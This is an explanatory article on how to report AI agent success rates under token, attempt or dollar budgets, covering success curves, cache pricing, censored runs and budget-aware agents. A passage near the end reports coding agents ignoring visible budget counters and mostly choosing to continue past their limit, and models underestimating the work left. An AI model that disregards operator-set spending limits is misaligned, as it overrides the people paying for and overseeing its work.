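# Reporting success rates of AI agents under attempt or token budgets

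## What does it mean for an agent to succeed within a budget?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It calls a tool, such as one that runs a command or edits a file, reads the result and chooses the next step. Evaluators usually measure an agent's performance by its success rate, the share of tasks (or of repeated tries at one task) on which it reaches a set goal. This rate depends on how long the agent may work and how often it may try again, so it has a definite meaning only together with a budget. Evaluators state budgets in tokens (the word fragments the model reads and writes), attempts, test evaluations, money or hours.

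One model has had two quite different results on FrontierMath Erdős, a test that the research organisation Epoch AI released in September 2026. The test consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all of them open in August 2026. A model solves one by writing a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each made one official attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2, and the other four models solved none. Epoch also ran Astra on the same conjectures outside the official protocol, with more money per attempt and changes to the agent's setup. Across all its attempts, official and unofficial, Astra solved 5. The official run cost roughly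 $20,000 and the whole effort more than $220,000.

Epoch AI counts only the 2 of 68 (3%) as Astra's score, because the other attempts had unequal budgets and some conjectures got more tries than others. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the paper behind the test, lists the cost of every solution. Four attempts solved the three extra conjectures, at 363, 405, 617 and 1,384 dollars. Each cost more than 300 dollars, so the larger allowance per attempt seems to have mattered more than the repetition, though three or four attempts per conjecture are too few to be sure. Of the remaining 63 conjectures, 56 got two to five completed attempts each, 172 in all, and none was solved.

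The test's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), gives a third number. By 29 October 2026 it listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. This count doesn't correspond to any single budget, because it combines Epoch's attempts with those of people and companies who worked under no common limit.

### The terms

A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task, from a fresh start until the agent succeeds, stops or reaches a limit. An *attempt* is a run that counts as one of several independent tries at the same task. For example, Astra made six attempts at Erdős problem 74 and solved it in all six. A *submission* is an answer that the agent hands in during a run, and one run may contain many. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security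 Institute, allowed up to 999 submissions per run. The public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, allows one submission per run and requires five runs per task. Reports often use "attempt" for both runs and submissions, but an agent making a second submission within a run still has access to its earlier work, while an agent on a second run starts from nothing.

The *target* is the result that counts as success, such as a proof that passes the checker, a program that passes all its tests, or a score above some threshold. The *cost to target* is the amount of the resource a run has used when it first reaches the target. For Astra's two official solutions, it was 218 dollars (15 hours) and 247 dollars (16 hours). It can vary considerably between runs on the same task. The six solutions of problem 74 cost between 47 and 271 dollars, although the agent's setup also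 varied among them.

The *budget* is the amount of a resource within which a run must reach the target to count as a success, and the *cap* is the amount at which the evaluator cuts the run off. If T is a run's cost to target and b is the budget, the run succeeds within the budget exactly when T ≤ b. Budget and cap are easy to confuse because they are often the same number, but in Epoch's official run they differed by accident. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the evaluation software metered its spending at the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, so the runs that the software cut off at a nominal $300 had actually used between $545 and $572.

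Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by recalculating every run at the real prices and counting only solutions that cost 300 dollars or less. Runs were therefore capped at about 550 dollars, but the budget for a counted solution was 300. One official run disproved problem 1 at 405 dollars, which was under the cap but over the budget. Without the correction, Astra's score would have been 3 of 68. The figure of 20,000 dollars for the whole run also fits the budget rather than the cap, since 65 failures at 545 dollars or more would come to over 35,000. The correction could not change what Astra saw during the runs. When it had spent 300 real dollars, its budget display showed about 160, and an agent that sees the true remainder might pace its work differently.

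### The unit of the budget

Published limits use different units that are hard to convert. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) gives each agent 250 steps and two hours per task but does not separately limit total output tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count the tokens that the model under test reads and writes, including its reasoning, but not those of any second model that grades the answers. To compare their budgets with earlier practice, they used their own records to work out how many tokens agents had used by the time a published limit would have stopped them. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, published limits of 50 to 250 turns corresponded to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens, a more than thirtyfold range. Of the 61 sources they checked, 69% gave no token limit, 77% no time limit and 46% no number of submissions per run.

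Token use can grow faster than the number of turns because an agent's software sends the model the whole conversation again at every step, so each step uses more input tokens than the last. Providers reduce the expense by storing the part the model has already processed in a *cache*, and they charge much less for reading from the cache than for processing new input. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, examined the token use and cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 software problems. Cache reads accounted for more tokens and more dollars than any other category in every phase of the work, even though by their account an output token cost roughly 80 times as much as a cached one.

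So a "token budget" depends heavily on how much a cached token counts. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that speed up programs, writes the choice as a weighted sum:

cost = w_in × new input + w_cache × cached input + w_out × output

With weights of 1, 1 and 1, every prompt counts in full. With 1, 0 and 1, each piece of context counts only once, when it first appears. The benchmark's default of 1, 0.1 and 1 counts cached input at a tenth of the normal rate. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), by contrast, counts each output token four times, and its weights reduce the total for one evaluation from 8.13 billion raw tokens to 1.38 billion.

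Such choices can reverse the ranking of two agents. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tests agents on an archive of scanned financial records and reports their consumption in enough detail to compare the units. The token totals below are sums of its separate entries.

| Agent | Time, all attempts (hours) | Total tokens per attempt (millions) | Output tokens per attempt (thousands) | Mean cost per attempt (dollars) |
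|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24.9 | 2.5 | 16.1 | 1.56 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.4 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.7 | 4.3 | 34.4 | 2.45 |

Of the first two agents, Opus uses less time and fewer total tokens, while Sol uses fewer output tokens and costs less. The ranking also depends on which of the weights in *HPCAgent-Bench* is applied to cached tokens, if tokens written to the cache are treated as new input. Opus uses less when cached tokens count in full. The two are almost level when cached tokens count for a tenth (0.40 million for Opus and 0.39 million for Sol), and Sol uses less when they count for nothing (0.12 million against 0.17 million). These figures indicate which agent a given cap would cut off sooner, but not which succeeds more often. On average, a cap on total tokens is tighter for Sol and a cap on dollars is tighter for Opus.

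Dollars can add up unlike things, but the total depends on a price list and on the state of the cache. In the prices that *TreasuryQA Bench* used, an output token costs 12 times as much as a cached one for Grok and about 170 times as much for DeepSeek, so rereading long histories is far more expensive, relative to producing output, with Grok than with DeepSeek. Timing also matters, because it can determine whether tokens are written to the cache or read from it. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that its provider charged 1.25 times the normal input price for a write and 0.10 times for a read, so identical work could differ about 12.5-fold in dollars. *Context Has a Price* (2026) recommends that evaluators report uncached, cached and output tokens separately and state their conclusions for a range of prices. That seems right, since the mistake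 in the Erdős run could be corrected only because the token counts were available.

A budget counted in evaluations also leaves out the work an agent does between them. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), agents searched for better programs for two tasks, packing items into bins and scheduling jobs in a machine shop. Each formal evaluation scored a program on hidden test cases and used one unit of the budget, even when the program crashed. Between evaluations, the agents could write and run their own experiments, which used none of the budget. The comparison included a version of the system without experiments.

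The system with experiments pulled ahead within the first ten formal evaluations, on both tasks and with all three language models. On the scheduling task, the result changes when performance is plotted against dollars. The version without experiments made cheap early gains. With one model, the full system caught up only after spending about as much as a complete run of the version without experiments, and with the other two it had to spend more. An evaluator with a small dollar budget would therefore have preferred the version without experiments, even though it loses when the budget is counted in evaluations. The dollar figures cover only the language model, so neither measure includes the computing time of the experiments. This omission hardly matters for short scripts, but it would matter for an agent that trains models as part of its task.

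The same study shows how much cache prices can affect a cost comparison. In five of six combinations of task and model, Peng and colleagues' system needed at most 20 evaluations to match the final quality that OpenEvolve, an existing search system that runs no experiments, reached in runs of up to 180. A complete run of their system on the packing task cost less than OpenEvolve's with DeepSeek ($1.08 against $3.06) but far more with GLM ($4.48 against $0.69). Their system drew 99% of its input from the cache, and GLM's price for cached input was ten times DeepSeek's. At equal spending with GLM, the two systems packed about equally well, even though Peng and colleagues' system had a large lead when compared by number of evaluations.

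An agent can also take less time but cost more. *SWE-Serve* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on engineering tasks, once with the same simple agent program for both and once with a program specific to each model. With the specific programs, both models finished sooner on average but cost more and solved somewhat fewer tasks.

No budget unit suits every purpose. Dollars are useful to a buyer, but dollar figures go out of date when prices change. Total tokens avoid this problem but count a cheap reread token the same as an expensive new one. The number of evaluations makes sense as a unit when the test itself is the scarce resource, as with a slow simulation or a laboratory measurement.

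### Ten runs of one agent

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes ten runs on one task, and the evaluator stops each run at 10 million total tokens.

| Runs | Tokens used | How the run ended | Cost to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | success | 1 million |
| B, C | 2 million each | success | 2 million |
| D | 4 million | success | 4 million |
| E | 7 million | success | 7 million |
| F, G, H | 10 million each | failure at the cap | not observed |
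| I, J | 3 million each | the agent gave up by itself | none |

At a budget of 2 million tokens, runs A, B and C have reached the target, so the success rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. At 5 million, run D has also reached it and the rate is 40%. At 10 million, the rate is 50%. All three rates are correct for the same agent and task, and repeating the calculation for every budget up to the cap gives the success curve. The denominator is always all ten runs, including I and J, which gave up long before the cap. Excluding those two would raise the rate at 10 million to 63%, but that figure would describe an agent that never gives up, and this agent sometimes does.

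Calculations from such records usually assume that the runs are independent, meaning that if you already know the agent's chance of success on the task, learning the outcome of one run doesn't help you predict another. Tosses of a bent coin are independent: heads may come up 70% of the time, but getting heads on one toss doesn't make heads more likely on the next. Runs are not independent if one can affect another, as when run B can read notes that run A left behind, or if something affects several at once, as when a server fault slows F, G and H. In the experiments of Peng and colleagues, three agents worked side by side and could read one another's programs, so the three together counted as one run, and the comparison between methods used five separate runs of each. Ten runs that influence one another provide less information than ten independent runs, so error bars that ignore this are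 too narrow.

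## How is the share of successful runs plotted against a budget?

Five of the ten runs succeeded, reaching the target after 1, 2, 2, 4 and 7 million tokens. The success curve starts at zero and rises by one tenth for each success. It rises by two tenths at 2 million tokens because runs B and C tie there, and it stays flat between these points.

| Budget (million tokens) | Runs that have reached the target | Height of the curve |
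|---|---|---|
| below 1 | none | 0% |
| 1 to just under 2 | A | 10% |
| 2 to just under 4 | A, B, C | 30% |
| 4 to just under 7 | A, B, C, D | 40% |
| 7 to 10 | A, B, C, D, E | 50% |

If the evaluator divided by the five successes instead of all ten runs, the curve would be at 60% at 2 million tokens and reach 100% at 7 million. It would then show only how many tokens the successful runs needed, so an agent that fails 95 times in 100 could have the same curve as one that never fails.

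With n runs, and T_i for the cost to target of run i, the height of the curve at budget b is

F(b) = (number of runs with T_i ≤ b) / n

*Benchmarking Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithms* (Moré and Wild, 2008) treats a failed run as needing an infinite budget. The run therefore counts in the denominator n but never in the numerator, however large the budget b becomes.

McFadyen and colleagues use an equivalent formula that also covers partial scores. They write s_i for the best score among a run's submissions and κ_i for the tokens the run had used when it first got that score:

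S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The curve is the average of S_i(t) over all runs. On a pass-or-fail task, s_i is 1 or 0, so the average equals F. On HealthBench, a grader model marks medical answers against criteria written by doctors, and scores can be anywhere from 0 to 1. A run gets no credit until it reaches its best score. Suppose a run submits answers that score 0.4 after 1 million tokens, 0.6 after 3 million and 0.7 after 8 million. The formula gives it 0 until 8 million tokens and 0.7 from then on, although a user who stopped it at 3 million would have had an answer that scored 0.6.

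Crediting the best score so far would produce a curve at least as high as the formula's at every budget and equally high at the cap, so the formula can overstate what a larger budget adds. On HealthBench, this effect must be tiny beyond 16,000 tokens, because McFadyen and colleagues measured a gain of only 0.3 points between 16,000 and 10 million tokens.

The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal ratios, and 1 million is as far from 2 million as 5 million is from 10 million. This lets one plot show token counts that range from thousands to millions. It also makes a horizontal shift between two curves represent a factor in speed, as Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) point out in *COCO: Performance Assessment* for COCO, a software platform for comparing optimisation algorithms. If a second agent needed half as many tokens for each of its five successes,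 its curve would have the same shape and lie the same distance to the left throughout. On a linear axis, the gap would grow from half a million tokens at the first success to 3.5 million at the last.

The curve should end at the cap, and the end should be marked. The flat stretch between 7 and 10 million tokens is based on observation, because runs F, G and H continued through it without success. There are no observations beyond 10 million, and extending the line would suggest that there were. McFadyen and colleagues draw a solid vertical line at their own cap and dashed lines at the budgets common in published evaluations, so readers can see how much of the curve an ordinary evaluation would have missed. COCO's plots mark the median length of the unsuccessful runs with a cross, and use simulated restarts to continue the curve beyond it.

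### Fixed budget or fixed share

A vertical cut through a success curve starts from a budget and gives the share of runs that succeed within it, such as 40% at 5 million tokens. A horizontal cut starts from a share and gives the smallest budget that achieves it, such as 2 million tokens for 30% of the runs and 7 million for 50%. The budget for 60% is unknown, but it is more than 10 million tokens, if the agent can reach 60% at all. The share cannot exceed 80% in these ten runs under any cap, because the agent gave up in runs I and J.

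Hansen and colleagues describe both readings, but when they compare algorithms they prefer to fix a target and count the evaluations needed to reach it. Their argument concerns a different graph, in which each run has its own line showing the best quality it has found so far. A vertical cut through that graph compares the quality that two algorithms have reached after the same number of evaluations. If algorithm A's error is half of B's, we cannot say in general how much harder the smaller error was to reach, because that depends on the problem and on the two values. A horizontal cut compares the evaluations that A and B needed to reach the same error. If A needed half as many, it is twice as fast, and "twice as fast" means the same thing on every problem.

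The argument is much weaker for pass-or-fail tasks, because the target is already fixed and the height of the success curve at a given budget is simply the share of runs that succeeded. On a single task, a rise from 20% to 40% means twice as many successes from the same number of runs. Part of the argument still applies when the runs come from many tasks. The tasks that take an agent from 40% to 60% may be much harder than those that took it from 20% to 40%, so equal increases in the share need not mean equal increases in ability.

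A vertical cut shows a tie between two agents that both solve every task within the budget, even if one used a tenth as many tokens as the other. A horizontal cut gives no number for an agent that never reaches the chosen share.

Whether to read the curve vertically or horizontally depends on what the user has to decide. Hoos and Stützle (2013, first published in 1998) distinguish three situations in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*. If there is no time limit, the mean running time may be enough. If there is a limit, the right measure is the probability of finding a solution within it, and the mean is close to meaningless. If a solution gradually loses value over time, only the whole curve is enough. A company that allows its agent five dollars per task is in the second situation and should read the curve vertically. If it is still deciding how much to allow, the horizontal reading is more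 useful.

### Where the curve comes from

Hoos and Stützle wrote about Las Vegas algorithms. These make random choices, so their running time varies from run to run, but any solution they return is correct. An agent that can only succeed by passing a reliable checker is similar. Hoos and Stützle recommended running a Las Vegas algorithm many times on a single problem with a very high cutoff, and plotting the share of all runs that succeed within each number of steps. They called this curve the run-time distribution.

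The usual practice was to report mean running times, which wastes a lot of information. If an algorithm takes 100 seconds on average, the mean alone guarantees only that 10,000 seconds are enough for a 99% chance of a solution. Knowing that the standard deviation is also 100 seconds lowers that figure to 1,100 seconds. If the run-time distribution is known to be exponential, meaning that an unfinished run has the same chance of success in the next second however long it has already lasted, the figure is 460 seconds.

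Curves can also cross, and then no single ranking holds at every budget. Hoos and Stützle compared two algorithms on one problem. The first did better up to about 120 steps, but its success rate levelled off near 9%, while the second kept improving. The first would therefore have looked better in an experiment with a cutoff of 100 steps, but worse in one with a cutoff of 1,000.

Moré and Wild developed the same kind of curve, which they called a data profile, for problems in which every evaluation is a simulation that takes a lot of computation. Their three solvers were deterministic, so one run per problem was enough, and the height of the curve is the share of problems solved instead of the share of successful runs. Because problems with more variables need more evaluations, they divided the number of evaluations by the number of variables plus one. At one level of accuracy on smooth problems,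 the best solver solved almost 35% of the problems within a budget of 10 of these units, and the other two solved roughly 10%. Read horizontally, the same curves show that the three solvers needed 20, 35 and 55 units to solve half of the problems.

The standard plot at the time, the performance profile, could not show these numbers because it divides the computation each solver uses on a problem by the computation the fastest solver uses on it. Moré and Wild constructed a case in which this misleads a user with a small budget into choosing the wrong solver. To use illustrative numbers, suppose one solver solves 40 of 100 problems using 10 units of computation on each, and another solves the remaining 60 using 30 units on each. Each solver is the fastest on every problem it can solve, so the performance profile puts the second ahead at every point, 60% to 40%. But with a budget of 20 units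 per problem, the second solver solves nothing.

### Several targets in one run

Many tasks have no single point at which the agent has succeeded. A program can become 10% faster or ten times faster, and a medical answer can meet some of the criteria. The evaluator can then set several targets, record the cost of reaching each one, and count pairs of runs and targets:

F(b) = (number of run–target pairs reached within b) / (number of runs × number of targets)

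COCO typically uses 51 targets, with errors ranging from 100 down to 10⁻⁸. In an agent evaluation, the task may already define the targets. McFadyen and colleagues score The Last Ones, a long simulated cyberattack, by 32 milestones, each of which could serve as a target.

With only a few targets, the curve depends on where they lie. If the targets are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the run that scored 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 has reached one of the three (33%) after 1 million tokens and two (67%) after both 3 million and 8 million. The curve is therefore below the run's score at first, then above it, then slightly below it again. As more targets are spaced evenly from 0 to 1, the share reached approaches the run's best score so far, and the curve for many runs approaches the average of these best scores.

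López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues prove the general version of this result in *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (2024). They recommend calculating the limit directly so that the evaluator doesn't have to choose targets, but the evaluator must still choose the range and scale of the scores. In their analysis of COCO's test problems, they put the errors on a logarithmic scale to match COCO's targets, and a linear scale would have produced different curves.

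A single curve for all targets can't show whether an agent reaches mediocre results quickly and then gets stuck. Moré and Wild avoid this by drawing a separate curve for each of four accuracy levels, from 90% to 99.99999% of the best improvement any solver achieved. But adding a stronger solver to the comparison can make these targets harder for the other solvers to reach.

Ten runs with 51 targets give 510 run-target pairs and a smooth-looking curve, but the data still come from only ten runs. A run that has reached 0.75 must also have reached 0.5, so the budgets that one run needs to reach different targets are dependent, as the companion paper *COCO: A Platform for Comparing Continuous Optimizers* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) notes.

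Targets that a run never reaches need care in any summary of the curves. Vodopija, Tušar and Filipič (2023), in *Characterization of Constrained Continuous Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, measure the difference between two algorithms as the area between their curves on a logarithmic axis. If an algorithm misses a target, they record the full budget as the number of evaluations it needed, a choice they say has no particular meaning. An algorithm that reaches a target with its last evaluation then looks the same as one that never reaches it, so the area can understate the difference.

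### Runs with different caps

When all runs have the same cap, the formula for F needs no correction. For any budget up to 10 million tokens, the evaluator knows whether each of the ten runs had reached the target. Runs F, G and H are censored because the evaluator stopped them before they reached the target, which would have taken an unknown number of tokens above 10 million. Runs I and J ended on their own at 3 million, so they count as failures at 10 million and at any larger budget.

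Caps often differ unintentionally. If an evaluator limits turns or hours and then plots success against tokens, the runs stop at different points along the token axis. A success curve is exact up to the lowest cut-off, and all the cut-offs in Epoch's official Erdős run were above $300, so their unevenness did not affect the result at that budget. Sometimes the caps differ by design. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) predicts upper bounds on the number of interactions an agent needs for a task. Its method works within an average budget per task, so the limits can differ between tasks. For each task, it records the number of interactions to success or the limit, whichever is smaller.

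If the evaluator had cut off I and J at 3 million tokens while they were still working, the success rates up to 3 million would not change. At 10 million, the rate would have been 50% if both had gone on to fail and 70% if both had succeeded. Dropping the two runs gives 63%, but this ignores the fact that neither had succeeded by 3 million. It would also raise the rate at 2 million from 30% to 38%, even though we know how many of the ten runs had succeeded by then.

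The Kaplan–Meier estimate, published in 1958, uses each run for as long as the evaluator observed it. At each token or attempt count where a run succeeds, it calculates the share of runs still going just before that point that do not succeed there. Multiplying these shares together up to a given count estimates the proportion of runs that have not yet succeeded.

| Tokens (million) | Runs still going just before | Successes | Share continuing without success | Not yet successful |
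|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 70% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 56% |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 42% |

The estimated success rate at 10 million tokens is 100 − 42 = 58%. In symbols, with d_j successes among the n_j runs still going at cost t_j,

F(b) = 1 − the product of (1 − d_j / n_j) over all t_j ≤ b

Redistributing weights gives the same result. Each run starts with a weight of 10%. When the evaluator cuts off I and J, their combined 20% goes in equal parts to the five runs still going, raising each to 14%. A, B and C contribute 30% and D and E contribute 28%, for a total of 58%.

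This correction applies only to runs that the evaluator stopped. If the agent had given up in run I and only run J had been cut off, run I's 10% would still count as a failure, and run J's 10% would be split equally among the five remaining runs. Each of those would then weigh 12%, and the estimate would be 54%. If the agent had given up in both runs, as in the original example, the uncorrected 50% would be correct, and treating the runs as censored would wrongly give 58%. The log therefore has to record why each run ended, as well as its length.

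*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) makes the same distinction for language models that answer mathematics questions under a limit on output tokens. On one question, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens in one response and a wrong answer after 3,032 in another. In a third, it was still calculating when it reached the limit of 4,096. A wrong answer ends the response, just as giving up ends a run, while the unfinished response might have reached a right or wrong answer with more tokens.

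Jiang and colleagues also warn against calculating accuracy only among finished responses, because the set of finished responses changes with the budget. In the original ten runs, the success rate among finished runs is 100% at 2 million tokens (three of three), 67% at 5 million (four of six) and 71% at 10 million (five of seven). The rate falls and then rises, even though a larger budget cannot reduce the agent's chance of success.

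Researchers have also drawn Kaplan–Meier curves for agents whose runs all have the same limit. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps and records when they first make a claim that ends the episode. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) puts agents through a version of the marshmallow test and records the minute at which they give in. The Kaplan–Meier method corrects for runs being cut off at different points, so if the common limit is the only reason for censoring, the estimate is identical to the simple share of runs in which the event has not yet happened.

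The correction assumes that the runs the evaluator cut off would have done as well, from that point on, as those that continued. This is reasonable if a server shut down at a scheduled hour, or if the evaluator drew the caps at random in advance. It is wrong if someone stopped I and J because they looked hopeless. In that case, their chances were worse than those of the other five, and the true rate is probably closer to 50% than to 58%.

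Automatic rules can have the same effect. McFadyen and colleagues end a run early when a second model judges three or more consecutive submissions to be equivalent. A run that keeps submitting the same wrong answer probably has little chance of succeeding, so a Kaplan–Meier correction would overstate the agent's success rate. Their formula counts such a run as a failure if no submission was correct, which gives the success rate of the agent combined with the stopping rule. If nobody knows why runs were cut off, it is safer to report the range from 50% to 70%, which requires no assumption about how those runs would have ended.

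A limit on turns or hours can break the assumption in a less obvious way. Runs that use many tokens per turn reach a higher token count before they hit a turn limit, and they may also be the runs that are going badly and accumulating long error messages. In that case, the runs that continue past a given number of tokens are not representative of those that stopped before it.

### Curves averaged over tasks

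Most published curves combine runs on many tasks. Pooling all the runs gives more weight to tasks with more runs, so the evaluator should calculate one curve per task and then average the curves. An average of 50% at some budget can still mean either that the agent solves every task half of the time or that it always solves half of the tasks and never the rest. Another run on a failed task has an even chance of succeeding in the first case and no chance in the second.

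Averaging over tasks can also change the shape of the curve. For example, the number of tokens an agent needs to reach the target might be exponentially distributed on each of two tasks, with a median of 1 million on the easy task and 20 million on the hard one.

| Budget (million tokens) | Easy task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 16% | 56% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 29% | 65% |

The first 5 million tokens bring the average success rate to 56%, and the next 5 million add only 8 points. The average flattens because nearly all runs on the easy task have finished by then, leaving mostly runs on the hard one. On each task separately, an unfinished run is as likely to succeed in the second 5 million tokens as in the first. On the hard task, that chance is 16% both times. The flattening therefore doesn't show that the agent gets stuck after 5 million tokens and would do better to start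 afresh.

Hoos and Stützle found this effect in real data when they ran a search algorithm on 100 logic puzzles. Running times on single puzzles of this kind were roughly exponential, so no restart cutoff was better than another. But the curve averaged over all the puzzles seemed to have a best cutoff at about 750 steps. Restarting there would have helped with the easy puzzles at the expense of the hard ones.

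Pooling tasks can cause a related problem for the Kaplan–Meier estimate. If the runs on hard tasks have lower caps, for instance because they use up a time limit sooner, the estimate shifts their weight to runs on easier tasks and comes out too high. Calculating it separately for each task avoids this, provided that some runs on the hard tasks go on long enough.

Hansen and colleagues consider an average over problems meaningful when a user is about equally likely to face any of them and cannot easily tell them apart beforehand. They therefore never average over problems with different numbers of variables, because the user knows that number in advance and can use it to choose an algorithm. Similarly, someone who knows whether a job is a small bug fix or a new feature should look at a separate curve for each, because the best agent and the right budget may differ.

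## Does a long run show what the agent would do with a smaller budget?

In the ten-run example, the success curve is at 30% at 2 million tokens. Someone with a budget of 2 million tokens per run needs a slightly different number, the success rate of runs capped at 2 million. The ten records include no such runs because every run had a cap of 10 million.

F_c(b) is the success rate within budget b when the cap is c, with b and c in millions of tokens. The curve gives F_10(2), but this user needs F_2(2). The two are equal if the agent behaves the same way during its first 2 million tokens under either cap. It does if each step depends only on the run so far, not on the remaining budget. A cap that the agent cannot detect satisfies this condition, because a run capped at 2 million tokens looks the same to the agent as one capped at 10 million until the evaluator stops it.

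A long run may not show what the agent would do with a smaller budget if the prompt states the limit or a counter displays how much remains, because the agent can act on that information. The agent's software can also behave differently depending on the limit. For example, if it shortens the conversation history once a run has used half its budget, it does so after 1 million tokens under a 2-million-token cap but after 5 million under a 10-million-token cap.

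The error can go in either direction. Suppose that in run D the agent had a working program after 1.5 million tokens, but spent another 2.5 million testing it before submitting it. With a stated limit of 2 million, it might have skipped the tests and succeeded in time, which would raise the rate to 40%. In run C, hurrying might have made it miss a mistake, which would lower the rate to 20%. Without evidence about the agent, the evaluator can't tell which way to correct the curve.

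### Telling the agent its budget

An evaluator can follow the score along a single run or make separate runs with different budgets. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, says in a July 2026 note that the two methods are comparable only if each run depends on the past and not on expectations about the future, such as how the result will be scored. A person may plan a job differently with a week to do it than with a day. METR therefore recommends telling agents both their budget and the scoring rule, though it says the size of the effect is unclear.

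Telling an agent its budget conflicts with using long runs to estimate success at smaller budgets. If the evaluator tells the agent that it has 10 million tokens, the result at 10 million is a fair test, but the success rates at smaller budgets describe an agent that was planning for 10 million. If the evaluator doesn't tell the agent its budget, the success rates are valid at every budget up to the length of the run, but only for an agent that doesn't know its budget. To measure how an agent that knows its budget performs at 2, 5 and 10 million tokens, the evaluator needs a separate set of runs for each budget. Ten runs at each would use up to 170 million tokens, compared with up to 100 million for the ten long runs alone.

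### Do agents respond to a budget?

The conflict would disappear if agents ignored their budgets even when they could see them. *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, a study by Ramp Labs, suggests that some do. Ramp, the company behind the study, sells expense-management software. GPT-5.4 worked on software problems from SWE-bench Verified with an initial budget of 50,000 tokens per task. The prompt included a live count of the tokens used and left, and a warning that the task would fail if the agent went over.

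In more than 14,000 messages from several model families, no agent mentioned the budget. Ramp Labs reports that success rates, average spending and the number of turns did not change meaningfully, even when every token spent lowered the score. The agents could call a tool to request more budget, but never did in over 5,000 turns.

When the software forced the agent to choose between stopping and continuing at the limit, the agent continued 97% of the time if the prompt made continuing the default and 79% of the time if the prompt presented both options neutrally.

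Ramp Labs gives no success or spending figures for the comparison with and without the counter, so "not meaningfully" could still mean a difference of a few points. An agent can also react to a number without mentioning it. Ramp sells spending controls, so it has a commercial interest in the study's conclusion that companies need to control spending from outside the agent.

Search agents behaved differently in an earlier experiment. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a web search tool and a tool for opening pages, with a limit on the number of calls to each. Some agents also had a budget tracker, which showed the calls used and remaining after each tool response. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three question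 sets.

They also made separate runs with smaller limits for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

| Setup | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| No tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
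| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 |

An agent without the tracker doesn't know how many calls it has left, so cutting its 100-call runs off at 10 calls should give about the 10.3% in the first row. With the tracker and a 10-call limit, the agent opened almost twice as many pages and answered 12.8% correctly. A curve from runs without the tracker would therefore understate the tracker-equipped agent's success rate at 10 calls by about 2.5 points. Raising the limit to 100 calls increased that agent's success rate to 14.6%.

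These are averages of a few runs, and the two averages at 100 calls each have a reported spread of 1.2 points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Besides the count, the tracker included opening advice on how to use the tools at different budget levels and repeated instructions to make the best use of resources. Liu and colleagues therefore showed that the tracker as a whole changes behaviour, but not that the count alone does.

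The two experiments don't necessarily contradict each other, because they differ in many ways. An agent can easily plan around ten tool calls because each search uses one. Planning around 50,000 tokens is harder because the agent would have to estimate how many tokens the remaining work needs.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can make that estimate. Five models first worked without a budget constraint in four settings: box-pushing puzzles, web-style research questions, software problems and a simulated warehouse. For every turn except the last, the researchers then replayed the recorded run up to that point, added a summary of the resources used so far, and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or declare the task impossible. Because the researchers asked after the runs were finished, the tokens used for the estimates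 didn't count towards the task's total.

In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. A model's success rate was a poor guide to the quality of its estimates. On the software problems, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 72%, but only 30% of its estimated ranges contained the true value. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 58% of the problems, and 44% of its ranges contained the true value. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. They identified most failures only in the last fifth of the run.

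Even these late warnings could save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run when the model first declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were largest for GPT-5.2 Instant, but it also wrongly declared the task impossible at 6.6% of the points tested in successful runs, compared with 2.2% for Opus. A real system would save less because it would use extra tokens to ask the question at every turn.

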